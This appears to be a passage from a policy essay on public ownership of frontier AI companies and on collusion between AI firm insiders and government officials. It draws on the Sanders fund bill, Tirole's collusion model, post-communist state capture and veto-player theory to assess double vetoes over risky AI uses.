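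A court may undo the US government's 10% stake in Intel. Richard Paisner, an Intel shareholder, sued in March 2026, calling the deal illegal and "extortionary", and the Commerce Department moved the case to federal court in April (Bloomberg Law's *Intel’s Sale of 10% Stake to US Challenge Moves to Federal Court* (2026)). Congress could protect the stake by passing a House bill that would create a legal framework for such investments and cover existing ones (Patterson).

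### Half of every large AI company

Senator Bernie Sanders's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, introduced in the U.S. Senate on 18 June 2026, would go much further. It would tax AI companies with annual AI receipts above $200 million in shares instead of cash. Each company would issue enough new shares to give the government 50% of every class. American Action Forum's *An End to AI Competition?* explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create another 100. The bill also covers AI data centres, chips and advanced robotics, so the government would own half of the laboratories' main suppliers as well.

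Taking half of *every class* of stock would break a founder's control of the votes, which no other American proposal would do. The bill would require Meta to separate its AI business from its other businesses. If the AI business kept Meta's present share structure, Mark Zuckerberg's share of the votes would fall from roughly 60% to about 30%. The rule would also weaken safeguards. Anthropic's trustees choose directors through a special class of stock, and the government would apparently receive half of that too.

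An Independent Commission for Democratic AI would hold the votes. The president would appoint its seven members from lists supplied by House and Senate leaders, and the Senate would confirm them. No more than four could belong to one party. Members would serve five-year terms, publish their votes every quarter and hold no shares in AI companies.

*The Public Should Own Half of the Big A.I. Companies*, an opinion article from the Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, describes "equal representation" on each board and a power to block harmful decisions. The bill would probably give the commission more power than that. The commission must elect as many directors as its shares allow, and American companies normally fill each seat with whoever gets the most votes. If a company has 200 votes and the commission casts its 100 while the other shareholders cast only 80 of theirs, the commission wins every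 seat. It would fall short only if nearly all the other shareholders voted, and voted together. Unless a company had different election rules, the commission could therefore replace the whole board and, through it, the chief executive, which is command power even though Sanders presents it partly as a veto.

The commission's directors would have to promote worker welfare, public safety, fair competition, environmental sustainability and financial solvency, even against the company's interests, and nobody could sue them for doing so. An honest director could use this freedom to stop a reckless project, but a dishonest one could justify almost any order on public safety grounds, including an order to give a ministry an unrestricted model.

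Much then depends on whether the commission is really independent. Under the bill, the president could remove a commissioner only for "inefficiency, neglect of duty, or malfeasance in office". Eleven days after Sanders introduced the bill, the Supreme Court struck down a protection for Federal Trade Commission members with the same wording, quoted in Mayer Brown's *Supreme Court Overturns Independent Agency Removal Protections* (2026). DLA Piper's *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) concludes that presidents can now dismiss the heads of most independent agencies at will, though the Court treated the Federal Reserve differently.

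Sanders's commission sits inside the Treasury and would run companies, so it would be hard to liken it to a central bank. A president could probably dismiss the commissioners who opposed him and keep the rest. The remaining members could then choose new directors, who could choose new chief executives at all the leading AI firms in the same month, whereas Putin needed almost a year to do this at one company.

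Payments to the public could add to the pressure. *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, from Senator Bernie Sanders' office, estimates that paying out 5% of the fund each year would give everyone more than $1,000. Avi-Yonah, in *Should the Government Control the Major AI Firms?*, points out that AI companies don't usually pay dividends, so a public fund would have to sell shares to raise money. Under the Sanders bill, payouts need not involve selling shares. To make payouts without selling shares, the commission would have to make the boards pay dividends, and a president who had promised voters a cheque before an election would have a strong reason to insist on them.

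By mid-August the bill had one sponsor and was with the Senate Finance Committee, according to BillTrack50's *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act* (2026). Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law in a Republican Congress. It will lapse in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first.

### Trump's partnership and OpenAI's 5%

President Trump prefers deals to a tax. On 5 June he said the government might take stakes in leading AI companies, and named OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI (Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes* (2026)). He suggested that pieces could go to the public, so that "the American public essentially becomes a partner" (The Daily Signal's *America, the Hedge Fund* (2026)).

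On 2 July, the *Financial Times* reported OpenAI's idea of giving the government a 5% stake (BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI may hand Trump a 5% stake* (2026)). The idea does not seem to have led to a deal. In early November, *Scaling Sovereign Wealth* (Wu, 2026) still described it as a proposal.

A five per cent stake in OpenAI would give officials almost no formal power, because the OpenAI Foundation appoints the company's directors. Altman says he wants Americans to share in the gains. Mallaby suspects that Altman mainly wants investors to believe the government is on his side and will steer contracts to OpenAI. When a government owns part of a firm, the firm can also gain influence over the government, so a small stake might weaken the regulator more than it strengthens the president.

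### Which designs give incumbents the most power?

| Design | What incumbents gain | Effect on company insiders |
|---|---|---|
| Shares given directly to citizens | Credit with voters, but no votes in the firm | Little, since millions of small owners rarely act together |
| Non-voting shares held by the state | A financial interest, and the threat of selling | None directly; a state that profits may regulate less strictly |
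| Votes tied to the board, as at Intel | Similar, plus free votes in the exceptions | Strengthens the existing directors |
| Voting shares in an independent fund | Little if the fund's managers are secure in their jobs | Could outvote a founder |
| Voting shares held by a minister | A say in electing directors, and control if the stake is large | Could outvote a founder |
| A minority of board seats | Inside information and a voice in choosing the chief executive | A director could ask about secret projects |
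| A majority of board seats | Command power | Could dismiss the chief executive |

The risk from an independent fund is the hardest to judge, because it depends on laws outside the company. The Hoover Institution cites Canada's public pension fund as perhaps the clearest success. The fund's own board hires its managers and sets investment policy, and changing its governing law takes broad agreement between the federal government and the provinces. The United States has no equivalent safeguard. One party that controlled Congress and the presidency could often rewrite a fund's rules alone, and after the June ruling, a president might not need Congress.

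In the 1930s, Congress considered letting Social Security invest its reserves in private companies. Senator Arthur Vandenberg, a Republican who supported the programme, worried that this would concentrate too much economic and political power in Washington, and many supporters of the New Deal agreed. According to the Hoover Institution, the compromise confined the reserves to special Treasury securities. Social Security gave up any profit from shares, but no president gained shareholder votes to misuse.

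Supporters of public ownership have two reasons. One is that AI companies were built on everyone's writing and data and may destroy many people's jobs, so the public deserves part of the profits. The other is that a few executives shouldn't decide alone what happens to such a powerful technology. Avi-Yonah thinks the second reason is more important, and would add a golden share because he considers limited voting rights too weak.

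The public can share in the gains without giving officials any votes. Citizens could own shares directly, or Congress could tax the profits in cash. The Hoover Institution warns that taking equity could discourage investment and innovation, and a 50% transfer would probably do so more than a 5% gift. That economic harm is serious, but it is separate from the risk of capture.

The case for oversight is stronger, though supporters tend to compare public shares with no oversight at all. A director chosen by the government could ask who has access to an unrestricted model, but so could a resident inspector, who can't dismiss the chief executive. In the break-even test, board seats raise *c* a good deal and add little to *e* once a firm already has competent inspectors. Supporters could rightly reply that inspectors only report problems, while a majority of directors can act on them immediately,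 but that same power makes the seats valuable to a would-be autocrat.

A government that owns part of every firm could also coordinate rivals. The Sanders bill bans this, but the American Action Forum doubts the ban could work when all the government's directors have the same goals. The Forum is concerned about prices and innovation, but the effect on capture could be worse, because a president with loyal directors at every firm could stop rivals from checking one another.

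Even with inspectors and cash taxes, Zuckerberg would still have most of the votes at Meta. Congress could address this by banning shares with extra votes at frontier AI firms. Ordinary investors could then outvote a founder, and officials would gain no votes. Investors might still tolerate a founder's abuses while the share price rose, but they could remove him if an inspector's report frightened them.

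## What if company insiders and officials act together?

The break-even test leaves out joint capture because it treats insiders and officials as rivals. A government-appointed director can question a founder about a secret project, but can also agree to keep quiet about it.

Each side can supply what the other finds hardest to get. A president who seized a firm openly would face court challenges, press scrutiny and probably resignations, but a willing founder could give her an unrestricted model and the people to run it. In return, she could approve his licences, investigate his rivals, classify the project so that staff can't discuss it, and pardon him for federal crimes.

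Insiders and officials can begin to collude without planning to. A founder might give an official's campaign free technical help and later receive a favorable ruling. By the time either asks for something plainly illegal, each may know enough to ruin the other.

The partners would have good reasons to distrust each other. The founder could secretly make the model loyal to himself, and the president could have him arrested once she had the model. Such distrust probably prevents some deals, but plenty of corrupt alliances have lasted for years without much trust.

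### What is an inspector's silence worth?

Economists have a standard model of this problem. Tirole (1985), in *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies*, analyses an organisation with three levels: a principal who wants something done, an agent who does it, and a supervisor who can see things about the agent that the principal can't. In one of his examples, the principal is a government, the supervisor is its defence department and the agent is a contractor. For frontier AI, the principal could be the legislature, the supervisor an inspectorate and the agent a firm.

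If nobody can make secret payments, the principal can pay the supervisor a fixed salary whatever the report contains, so the supervisor has no reason to lie. But a fixed salary also gives the supervisor no reason to refuse a favour in exchange for lying. Tirole imagines a production engineer who checks a sample of a worker's output for faulty pieces. If the owner cuts the worker's pay for each fault, the worker and the engineer can both gain by hiding the faults and splitting the money. When the owner can observe nothing except delivery, the engineer's reports become worthless and the owner would do better not to hire him. The reports need not be worthless if the owner later sees some evidence of quality, because he can then tie the engineer's pay to it.

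A simple version of the condition, with the risk of exposure added, is that a check fails if

**k × G > H + q × D**

- *G* is what the insiders gain if the official keeps quiet.
- *k* is the share of that gain which they can secretly turn into something the official values.
- *H* is what the official earns by reporting honestly, such as a bonus or promotion.
- *q* is the chance that someone exposes the deal.
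- *D* is what exposure would cost the official.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that an inspector's silence is worth $500 million to a founder and *k* is 20%, so the founder can offer the inspector favours worth up to $100 million. An honest report would be worth $1 million to the inspector's career, and staying silent carries a 10% chance of an exposure that would cost him $20 million. He would therefore accept any offer above $3 million. If his silence were worth less than $15 million to the founder, the founder couldn't offer that much, and the inspector would report the firm. Better detection alone wouldn't prevent the $500 million deal, because even if exposure were certain, the inspector would accept anything above $21 million.

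Bribing an official can cost far less than the official's help is worth. South Korean courts found that Lee Jae-yong, Samsung's heir, paid about 8.7 billion won (roughly $8 million) in bribes while seeking President Park Geun-hye's support for his succession. Control of Samsung was worth vastly more. In 2015 the state pension fund voted for a merger that strengthened Lee's control of the group, and a court later convicted a former health minister of pressuring the fund. Courts acquitted Lee of separate charges that the merger itself broke financial law. Park lost her office, and she and Lee both went to prison, but later presidents pardoned them.

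Advanced AI could make every term in the condition worse. *G* might be a share in running a country. *k* could be close to 1, because access to a powerful model may be exactly what the official wants, and giving access looks much more innocent than sending money. Penalties would also deter less, since a plotter who expects to control the courts afterwards has to fear punishment only if the plot fails.

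Tirole thinks that people who collude mostly secretly reward each other with things other than money. He cites the French sociologist Michel Crozier, who found that foremen in a state tobacco monopoly usually sided with their workers and gave poor information about them. Long relationships make such loyalty easier to sustain, and Tirole suggests this is one reason organizations use outside consultants and civil servants change posts often. An AI inspectorate could also rotate its staff, although it would lose some of their knowledge of each firm.

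An official can also take a bribe not to look. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) adds deals in which the agent pays the supervisor to stop looking, and finds that the principal can ignore this danger if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. *On Monitoring and Collusion in Hierarchies* (Kessler, 2000) finds that collusion costs the principal nothing extra if the supervisor reports "hard" information, roughly evidence that nobody can forge. These are simplified models of a worker's productivity and effort, so they don't apply neatly to a founder with political ambitions. Still, they are a reason to prefer automatic, tamper-proof logs to an inspector's general impressions. If several bodies received copies, the founder would also have to pay more than one person to keep quiet.

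Collusion affects both sides of the break-even test. In the starting case, a check removes 1 percentage point of insider capture and adds 0.5 points of official capture. If officials would join the insiders in 40% of the cases that the check would otherwise prevent, it removes only 0.6 points. If regular contact between regulators and the firm also creates a 0.2-point chance of joint capture, the check adds 0.7 points in total. With equal harms, a check that looked clearly worthwhile now does slightly more harm than good. (A second veto helps less than one might expect for the same reason, since one deal may win over both holders.)

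### How firms and officials traded favours after communism

Some of the best evidence on how common such trades can become is in *Seize the state, seize the day*, by Joel Hellman, Geraint Jones and Daniel Kaufmann. They used a 1999 survey of more than 3,000 firms in 22 formerly communist countries. Interviewers visited senior managers or owners and asked, among other things, how far six practices had affected their business:

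- the sale of parliamentary votes
- the sale of presidential decrees
- the sale of criminal court decisions
- the sale of commercial court decisions
- illicit payments to parties and campaigns
- the mishandling of central bank funds

The average share of firms reporting a significant effect was 41% in Azerbaijan, 32% in Russia and 7% in Hungary. These figures depend partly on what managers suspected their competitors of doing, so Hellman and his colleagues placed more trust in firms' reports of their own payments.

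Petty bribery, influence without payment and state capture differ in who keeps the proceeds. Petty bribery mainly enriches officials. Influence without payment, which large old firms often had through their ties to the state, mainly benefits the firm. In state capture, firms pay for favourable laws and both sides share the gains, which makes it the closest of the three to joint capture.

The firms that bought laws were typically new private companies with weak connections. Firms with insecure property rights were almost twice as likely to buy laws as those with better protection. Buyers grew faster than other firms only in countries where the practice was already widespread, and in those countries the enterprise sector as a whole grew about ten percentage points less over three years. Where capture was rare, the firms that tried it did worse than others.

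If AI firms behave similarly, later corrupt deals may be easier to make than the first ones because officials have learned what they can sell. Preventing the early deals would then be much easier than cleaning up afterwards. The finding on property rights is more awkward for supporters of strong government powers, because a firm that fears arbitrary orders has a reason to buy protection from the people who issue them. A badly designed check could therefore push an honest company towards the joint capture it was supposed to prevent.

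The survey is a limited guide to AI. Most of these firms presumably wanted contracts, court rulings or tax breaks rather than a share in ruling the country. Low scores weren't always reassuring either. Belarus and Uzbekistan scored low, probably because the state was so dominant that private firms had little chance of capturing it. Hungary's low score in 1999 did not predict what its government would do after 2010.

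Hellman and his colleagues estimate that moving from partial to fuller civil liberties could reduce the extent of capture by 15 to 30 percentage points. The estimate comes from comparing countries, which differ in many other ways, but it fits the Samsung case, where reporters and protesters helped break up the deal.

Kaufmann later wrote for the development organisation R4D that many scholars now count state leaders and political parties among the possible captors. He also stresses that state capture can be legal, because captors use their influence to change the law. Investigators who look only for bribes could therefore miss much joint capture.

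Russia also shows that the business partners in such an alliance can lose out. In 1995 a few bankers lent the government money, with shares in valuable state companies as collateral, and ended up owning most of those companies cheaply. Many of them then helped President Yeltsin win re-election in 1996. In July 2000 his successor, Vladimir Putin, told a meeting of leading businessmen that they had largely formed the state themselves and shouldn't complain about it. Within a few years, several of the richest were in exile or prison. An AI founder who helps a president escape the courts should likewise expect to need their protection later.

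### Would one project, or a public stake, bring the two sides closer?

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson of Forethought expect AI developers to work closely with the US government whether there is one developer or several. But they expect a single national project to be more tightly integrated with the government than several companies would be, because the government's attention is limited (there is only one president, for example). This integration would give the project resources besides AI and make the developer and the government less independent of each other.

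A single project would also lose the commercial pressure to share. A company with rivals has to sell its better models or lose customers, while a monopoly could keep them for itself and its friends in government. Officials could require the project to let other companies adapt its models and sell access to them. Hadshar and Davidson reply that such rules would be easier to abandon because they would depend on policy, not competitive survival. They also ask what would make a project obey its checks and balances once it had huge amounts of power. This problem is worse in joint capture, because the officials who should enforce the rules would themselves gain from breaking them.

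Having several companies doesn't guarantee independence, though. They may compete for a president's favour, much as new firms in post-communist countries bought laws to catch up with well-connected ones. The main advantage of several companies is that a favour to one usually hurts another, which has the expertise and the motive to complain. If the government did want a central project, Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting it to the early stages of training and to safety testing, and making it share models nearly as good as its best with private companies, which would leave its leaders with less to trade.

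Public ownership could give officials and company insiders a shared financial interest. Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders’ AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, share the senator's goals but think his proposal for the public to own half of the big AI companies would make corporate influence over government more likely. (The co-author is Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) If Nvidia's value doubled from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the value of the public's holding would double too, so the fund's managers would promote chip sales as eagerly as private investors do. The government would have a similar motive to remove regulations and suppress competition. Sanders and Schneier suspect that AI billionaires are open to the idea because they expect favourable policies worth more than the shares they give up.

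In the condition above, *H* could become negative. An official whose honest report might cut the value of a public fund by billions would be under pressure to stay silent even if nobody offered him anything.

Sanders and Schneier think dependence on oil companies has inhibited Norway's government from acting on climate change. That qualifies the favourable picture of Equinor, since a government that never misuses a company against political opponents may still regulate the industry too lightly. But Norway is an imperfect example of the harm done by state shareholdings, because its wealth fund invests only abroad and most of the state's oil income comes from taxes and direct ownership of oilfields. Taxes can therefore create dependence too, including the tax on data centres' energy use that Sanders and Schneier mention as an alternative, though an energy tax would not reward officials for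 raising one company's share price.

They also want governments to build public AI models to compete with private ones, as Swiss universities have done with Apertus. They accept that Apertus doesn't seriously compete with the latest commercial models. It would therefore do little to offset a founder's technical lead, but it could help train public experts who don't owe their careers to an AI company.

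### Ties between AI firms and governments in 2025 and 2026

In January 2025, leaders of OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank joined President Trump at the White House to announce Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment company chaired by the United Arab Emirates' national security adviser, was an early backer. That summer the Pentagon awarded OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. The Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives and advisers as lieutenant colonels, including Meta's technology chief and OpenAI's product chief. OpenAI and Anthropic also offered their models to federal agencies for $1.

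Elon Musk spent more than $250 million on the 2024 election, mostly to help Trump, and then led the administration's cost-cutting drive until May 2025 while running xAI. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife gave $25 million to a pro-Trump political group in 2025, according to campaign filings. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI regulation.

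The US government also gained a financial interest in some of its decisions on chip exports. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licences. Officials who judge whether such a sale is safe therefore know the government earns money if they approve it.

These ties are public, and most are ordinary ways for companies to deal with governments. None is evidence that anyone used AI to gain or keep illegitimate power. Friendly relations also did not always lead to favorable treatment, since OpenAI still had to limit the release of GPT-5.6.

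Musk and Trump fell out publicly in June 2025, less than a year into their alliance. Trump threatened to cancel government contracts with Musk's companies, and Musk said he would retire the spacecraft that carries NASA's astronauts, then withdrew the threat within hours. Each man had serious leverage over the other. Their split is mildly reassuring about the risk of joint capture, although a quarrel between two people who both controlled advanced AI could be dangerous in other ways.

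### How can outsiders tell cooperation from joint capture?

Close contact also helps a state learn what firms are doing. Officials who never visit an AI company will depend on its press releases or on complaints from its competitors. The Commerce Department might have judged the Amazon report on Fable more quickly if its officials had already known the competing models well.

The sociologist Peter Evans made a broader case for contact between officials and business in his 1995 book *Embedded Autonomy*. He argued that South Korea's economic officials guided industry successfully because they had close ties to business, while merit-based careers kept them from simply serving it. The Samsung affair shows that officials can lose this independence while the ties remain. But keeping inspectors out of AI firms in response would be a mistake, because it would leave insider capture unchecked.

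Checking whether anyone outside the partnership can read the terms is therefore a better test than counting meetings. Some details have to stay secret from the public, but a congressional committee with members from both parties could see the whole agreement. If the committee can't get the agreement, it should assume that the terms cover more than testing.

What each side gets from the exchange also matters. A firm that gives officials early access to a model can reasonably expect a quicker safety decision, but the officials shouldn't also drop a tax case against the firm or get its help with an election. Outsiders can compare how regulators treat donors and critics who have done the same thing, though they would need several cases, since one generous ruling could be an honest mistake. How officials use the model is stronger evidence, but it is likely to come late.

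An earlier warning may come from how officials treat records and witnesses. Regulators normally want a firm to keep more logs and give auditors more access than it would like. If an official instead helps a firm delete its logs, replaces an inspector who has just found something, or supports the dismissal of an employee who reported it, Congress should investigate both the official and the firm before the next model is released.

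## Are combined public and private vetoes safer?

Under a double veto, which Davidson and colleagues recommend for especially dangerous projects, an AI firm can take a step only if both the firm and a public body agree. A founder or official with bad intentions would then need the other side's consent. In joint capture, however, both sides consent, so a second veto adds protection only to the extent that the two people holding the vetoes differ.

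*Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000) defines a veto player as a person or group whose agreement is needed to change the status quo. In ordinary American legislation, the veto players are the House, the Senate and the president. The theory predicts how hard change will be, not whether it would be good. Whether people should favor vetoes therefore depends on whether they like the status quo, which Tsebelis thinks is obvious but often forgotten.

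### A firm, a regulator and a line

Suppose a line from 0 to 10 measures how freely a government may use a firm's AI to watch its own citizens, where 0 is a ban and 10 is no limits. Each player has an *ideal point*, the rule it likes best, and prefers rules closer to it.

The firm's ideal point is 2, the regulator's is 6, and the present rule is at 4. The firm would accept anything from 0 to 4, because none of those rules is farther from 2 than the present one. The regulator would likewise accept anything from 4 to 8. The two ranges overlap only at 4, so the rule stays there. The set of changes that all the veto players prefer to the status quo, which Tsebelis calls the *winset*, is empty. It would be empty for any present rule between 2 and 6, because every change would move the rule farther from at least one player's ideal point.

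If a parliamentary committee whose ideal point is 5 also gets a veto, the protected range still runs from 2 to 6. Under the *absorption rule*, a veto player whose ideal point lies between those of the others has no effect on what can change.

Adding a spy agency at 9 would widen the protected range to between 2 and 9, but that isn't necessarily an improvement. If the rule had drifted to 8, the firm and the regulator could agree to tighten it to anything down to 4. Although the agency couldn't use its veto to loosen the rule, it would block any tightening.

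Next, suppose officials move the firm's position from 2 to 6, perhaps by threatening its licence. The firm and the regulator now both accept anything from 4 to 8. The law still requires two signatures, but both parties could sign off on a large expansion of government surveillance.

The committee at 5, which seemed useless before, now matters a little. It accepts nothing above 6, so it rules out 8 but still lets officials have almost exactly what they want. A committee at 3 would do far better because, now that the firm has moved, it would block every increase. Yet under the absorption rule, it too would have counted as redundant while the firm was at 2. Legislators who consider only today's disagreements might therefore abolish the one veto they will later need. A good backup against officials is a body that wants less surveillance than the present rule allows and doesn't depend on the firm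 for its opinion.

The basic model also leaves out bribes and favours. *Veto Players* (Tsebelis 2002) excludes cases where a player agrees in return for something else, such as getting its way on another issue, because allowing such trades would make almost any outcome possible. This simplification is sensible for studying labour law, but it leaves out much of the danger for an AI firm, since officials who want the firm's consent may also control its contracts and export licences.

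### How often would both vetoes fail?

The line shows what can change, but not how likely a veto holder is to agree to a misuse of AI. As an invented example, suppose the firm would agree to a proposed misuse 10% of the time and the government 20% of the time.

| Arrangement | Calculation | Chance that the misuse goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Only the firm has to agree | 10% | 10% |
| Only the government has to agree | 20% | 20% |
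| Both have to agree, and fail independently | 10% × 20% | 2% |
| Both have to agree, with a 5% chance of collusion | 5% + (95% × 2%) | 6.9% |
| Either can command the firm alone | 100% − (90% × 80%) | 28% |

A 5% chance of collusion more than triples the risk, to 6.9%, and accounts for most of that total. The double veto is still safer than relying on the firm alone, and would remain so until the chance of collusion passed about 8%, but nobody knows how likely collusion really is.

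The two vetoes can also fail together without collusion. A frightening report about a rival country's AI, for example, could easily sway executives and officials at the same time. Suppose one proposal in ten comes during a national emergency, when the firm wrongly approves 55% of the time and the government 65%. In calmer times, the rates are 5% and 15%. If their errors are otherwise independent, the chance that both fail is a little over 4%, about twice the 2% found by multiplying their average error rates of 10% and 20%.

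The choice of a third veto holder matters much more than simply having one. Adding a court that wrongly agrees 20% of the time would cut the 6.9% risk to about 1.4%, provided the court stays out of any deal between the other two holders. If the court joins their deal, the risk falls only to 5.4%.

The last row of the table is the most important for design, because some apparent double vetoes are closer to it: one side has a way round the other. If the firm can refuse a request but the government can then order it to comply, the firm's refusal has no effect and the risk is back at 20%. If the founder can also act without asking the government, the risk rises to 28%, which is worse than trusting either the government or the founder alone.

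### Bostrom's argument for private firms

A state-run AI project needs only the government's approval. Bostrom (2025), in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, treats this as one reason to leave artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as capable as people across most intellectual work) to private companies. His model would open those companies to investors worldwide, including foreign governments, while the host government regulated them. This would create what he calls "a kind of dual veto", since officials could block a dangerous product and the company could decline to build what officials wanted.

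He also expects a company to be more visible to the rest of society than a project run by the security services. During the Manhattan Project, only a handful of congressional leaders knew it existed. Harry Truman, the vice-president, learned of it after President Roosevelt died.

Bostrom is clear that the company's veto is real only if the government gives something up. He wants the host government to promise not to nationalise the company, tax it punitively or force foreign shareholders to sell. Laws and treaties would ideally back the promise. The company could also put data centres in several countries. Political and business elites would own shares, which would give them a personal reason to oppose a seizure. These measures are meant to stop the risk in the table from rising from 2% back to 20%.

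Critics doubt that anyone should now believe a promise from Washington not to seize AI companies. Bostrom replies that foreigners still readily buy American assets, so they evidently expect the country to respect property. That is a fair reply about bonds, but an AI company would need the government to restrain itself when seizing the company was most tempting, which is a much harder test. Bostrom himself thinks AI companies may be more exposed than arms manufacturers, because they could make enormous profits while employing few people. The Defense Production Act already lets the president make companies put government orders first.

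Other critics ask what would stop a company from using its own AI to take over. Bostrom answers that the host government could watch the company closely, and that people inside a state project might attempt the same thing. He thinks two vetoes may have some advantage here but calls the issue complicated. His own illustration includes a class of founder shares with 1,000 votes each, which complicates it further. He would also strengthen the board, but if founders can replace its members, they control the company's veto.

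The plan to give elites a stake also has a drawback. Bostrom compares it to the way multinationals protect themselves in risky countries by taking prominent local families as partners. Henisz (2009), in *The institutional environment for multinational investment*, accepts that a local partner can protect a foreign company from the government, but argues that the partner may also use its political connections against the company. This danger, he argues, grows when the contract between them is hard to enforce. A senator's family with a large holding in an AI firm might defend the firm from the president, or might help the president in exchange for control of the firm.

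Bostrom also expects ordinary regulation to fall behind if AI advances very quickly, and compares it to trying to run a military campaign by issuing regulations. Effective oversight might then require officials inside the company, frequent meetings with a government task force, or even a public-private partnership. He leaves open whether there should be one company or several. If there were one, the government could hinder that company's competitors and waive antitrust law.

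Officials would understand the firm better that way. But a company that owes its monopoly to the government is unlikely to refuse it much, so this version would tend to move the firm from 2 towards 6. Bostrom's argument against a state project is strongest when there are several firms and officials can inspect them without running them.

### Do more veto players restrain rulers?

Double vetoes over frontier AI firms have no track record. The closest evidence concerns vetoes inside governments, and most of it is about investment and economic growth.

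Henisz (2000), in *The Institutional Environment for Economic Growth*, built an index of political constraints from a line much like the one above. A ruler who needs nobody's agreement scores 0. For a ruler and an independent legislature, he considers the six possible orders of their two ideal points and the status quo. In two of them, the status quo lies in the middle and cannot change, which scores 1. In the other four, about half the line is open to an agreed change, which scores ½, so the average is ⅔. A third independent veto player raises the score to 0.80, a fourth to about 0.87 and a fifth to about 0.90, so most of the score comes from the first independent veto.

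Henisz then lowers the score when allies hold the vetoes. In 1990 Guyana had a president and a legislature, which would normally score 0.67, but the president's party held 42 of the 53 seats, so the country scored 0.24. James Madison similarly argued that the less alike the two chambers of Congress were, the less likely they were to form "sinister combinations".

Using data from up to 157 countries between 1960 and 1994, Henisz found that a one-standard-deviation rise in the index went with annual growth 0.5 to 0.9 percentage points faster. Henisz (2002) later studied more than 100 countries over two centuries and concluded, in *The institutional environment for infrastructure investment*, that limits on policy change are an important determinant of infrastructure investment. *Institutions, Volatility and Investment* estimates that Poland and Argentina would have received less than half as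 much foreign investment if their productivity growth had not become steadier after they adopted strong limits on the executive.

The usual explanation is that investors can't move a railway or a power station when a government breaks its word, so they build where rulers can't easily change the rules. The same reasoning applies to an AI data centre. These findings therefore support part of Bostrom's plan, because a promise not to seize a company is more believable when several independent bodies would have to agree to break it. They are much weaker evidence on whether vetoes stop a leader from misusing a company he doesn't want to own. Countries with effective vetoes also differ from others in many ways that a growth regression can't fully control for.

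Evidence on the rule of law is more directly relevant. *The Role of Veto Players in Economic Reform* (Gehlbach and Malesky, 2007) cites a 2004 study by Andrews and Montinola that links having more veto players to progress in establishing the rule of law. One plausible reason is that a corrupt bargain is harder to keep when more people have to join it.

But when Gehlbach and Malesky studied economic reform in 24 formerly communist countries, using Henisz's measure, they found that more veto players went with *more* change while the economy was still largely unreformed. The standard theory doesn't predict this, because it holds that another veto player can only make change harder or have no effect. After the first reforms, more veto players went with less change, as the theory predicts.

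Their explanation depends on who makes the final offer. If the surveillance rule starts at 0 and the firm, still at 2, sets it alone, the firm moves it to 2. If officials at 6 gain a veto and the right to make a take-it-or-leave-it proposal, they can propose 4, which the firm likes as much as 0, and the rule moves twice as far. This happens only if both sides want change in the same direction and the newcomer controls the proposal.

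This was good news for reformers, because the institutions that helped to start reform could also protect it. The published version, *The Contribution of Veto Players to Economic Reform* (2010), adds that veto players can weaken special interests that prefer inefficient reforms and make reversals less likely. In AI, the same mechanism might help a legislature to pass strong safeguards and keep them, or it might help officials to get more surveillance than a firm would have offered. Officials should therefore be able to reject a firm's proposal but not to write the next one. The Roman historian Livy, whom Tsebelis quotes, complained that tribunes who could only veto had no real share in governing, but that limit is an advantage in a regulator of AI firms.

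Tests of the theory also suggest that a formal role in decisions isn't enough to give someone an effective veto. Angelova, Bäck and colleagues (2017) examined about 5,600 reform measures in 13 West European countries. They found no support for the simplest form of the theory, but found that disagreement slowed reform in coalitions where every party's support was both necessary and sufficient for a majority. A director the rest of the board can outvote, or a regulator a minister can overrule, is in the weaker position of a party whose votes the coalition doesn't need.

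### What vetoes leave alone

A veto can't stop an act that needs no approval, and a founder often needs none to use the firm's best model internally. A ministry that already has an unrestricted model can use it against the opposition without a new licence. Legislators can require consent for more kinds of acts, but a founder who plants a secret loyalty in a model won't ask for permission. Inspectors have to discover such an act before anyone can veto it.

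Vetoes also protect bad arrangements as firmly as good ones. Henisz names German labour-market rules and Brazilian public finances as cases where checks locked in poor policy. More precisely, a veto protects the default, meaning whatever happens if the parties don't agree, which Tsebelis notes is usually but not necessarily the status quo. Suppose a ministry has temporary access to an unrestricted model, and the firm and the regulator each hold a veto over any departure from the default. If access continues until both agree to end it, either can keep it going. If the default is instead that access expires after 90 days unless both renew it, either can stop it by refusing to renew.

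Delay is the most familiar objection, and it is serious when a model is already doing harm. The earlier arithmetic reverses in this case. Suppose the firm fails to recognise a dangerous model 10% of the time, the government fails 20% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. If both must agree to halt the model, it keeps running 28% of the time. If either can halt it alone, it keeps running only 2% of the time, but there are more false alarms. If each would wrongly halt 5% of safe models, together they would halt nearly 10%. A halt by one side should therefore last days rather than months, and a judge should decide whether to extend it. Otherwise, officials could demand favours in exchange for agreeing to lift it.

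Counting vetoes may also miss the role of accountability in emergencies. Hicken, Satyanath and Sergenti studied how economies recovered after governments had to devalue their currencies. How broadly a country's chief executive was accountable predicted recovery more reliably than the number of obstacles to policy change. A currency crisis isn't an AI emergency, but the finding suggests asking whom the holder of emergency power answers to, as well as who can block them.

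Too many vetoes could give a leader a motive to act illegally. Tsebelis argues that a presidential system may collapse if it can't respond to sudden changes. Obstruction by South Korea's National Assembly preceded President Yoon's attempted self-coup, though the Assembly also helped defeat it. An AI law would face unnecessary opposition if it let several bodies block routine government work.

### Where should a firm need two signatures?

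A double veto suits rare, easily seen decisions that can wait a few weeks and where doing nothing is safe. Giving a ministry or an executive a model without its usual restrictions is probably the best example. Others are letting AI systems control weapons or police operations, switching off the logs that record how insiders use a model, and changing who may alter its weights. In each case, waiting does little harm to an honest applicant, and a dishonest one would have to persuade people with different interests.

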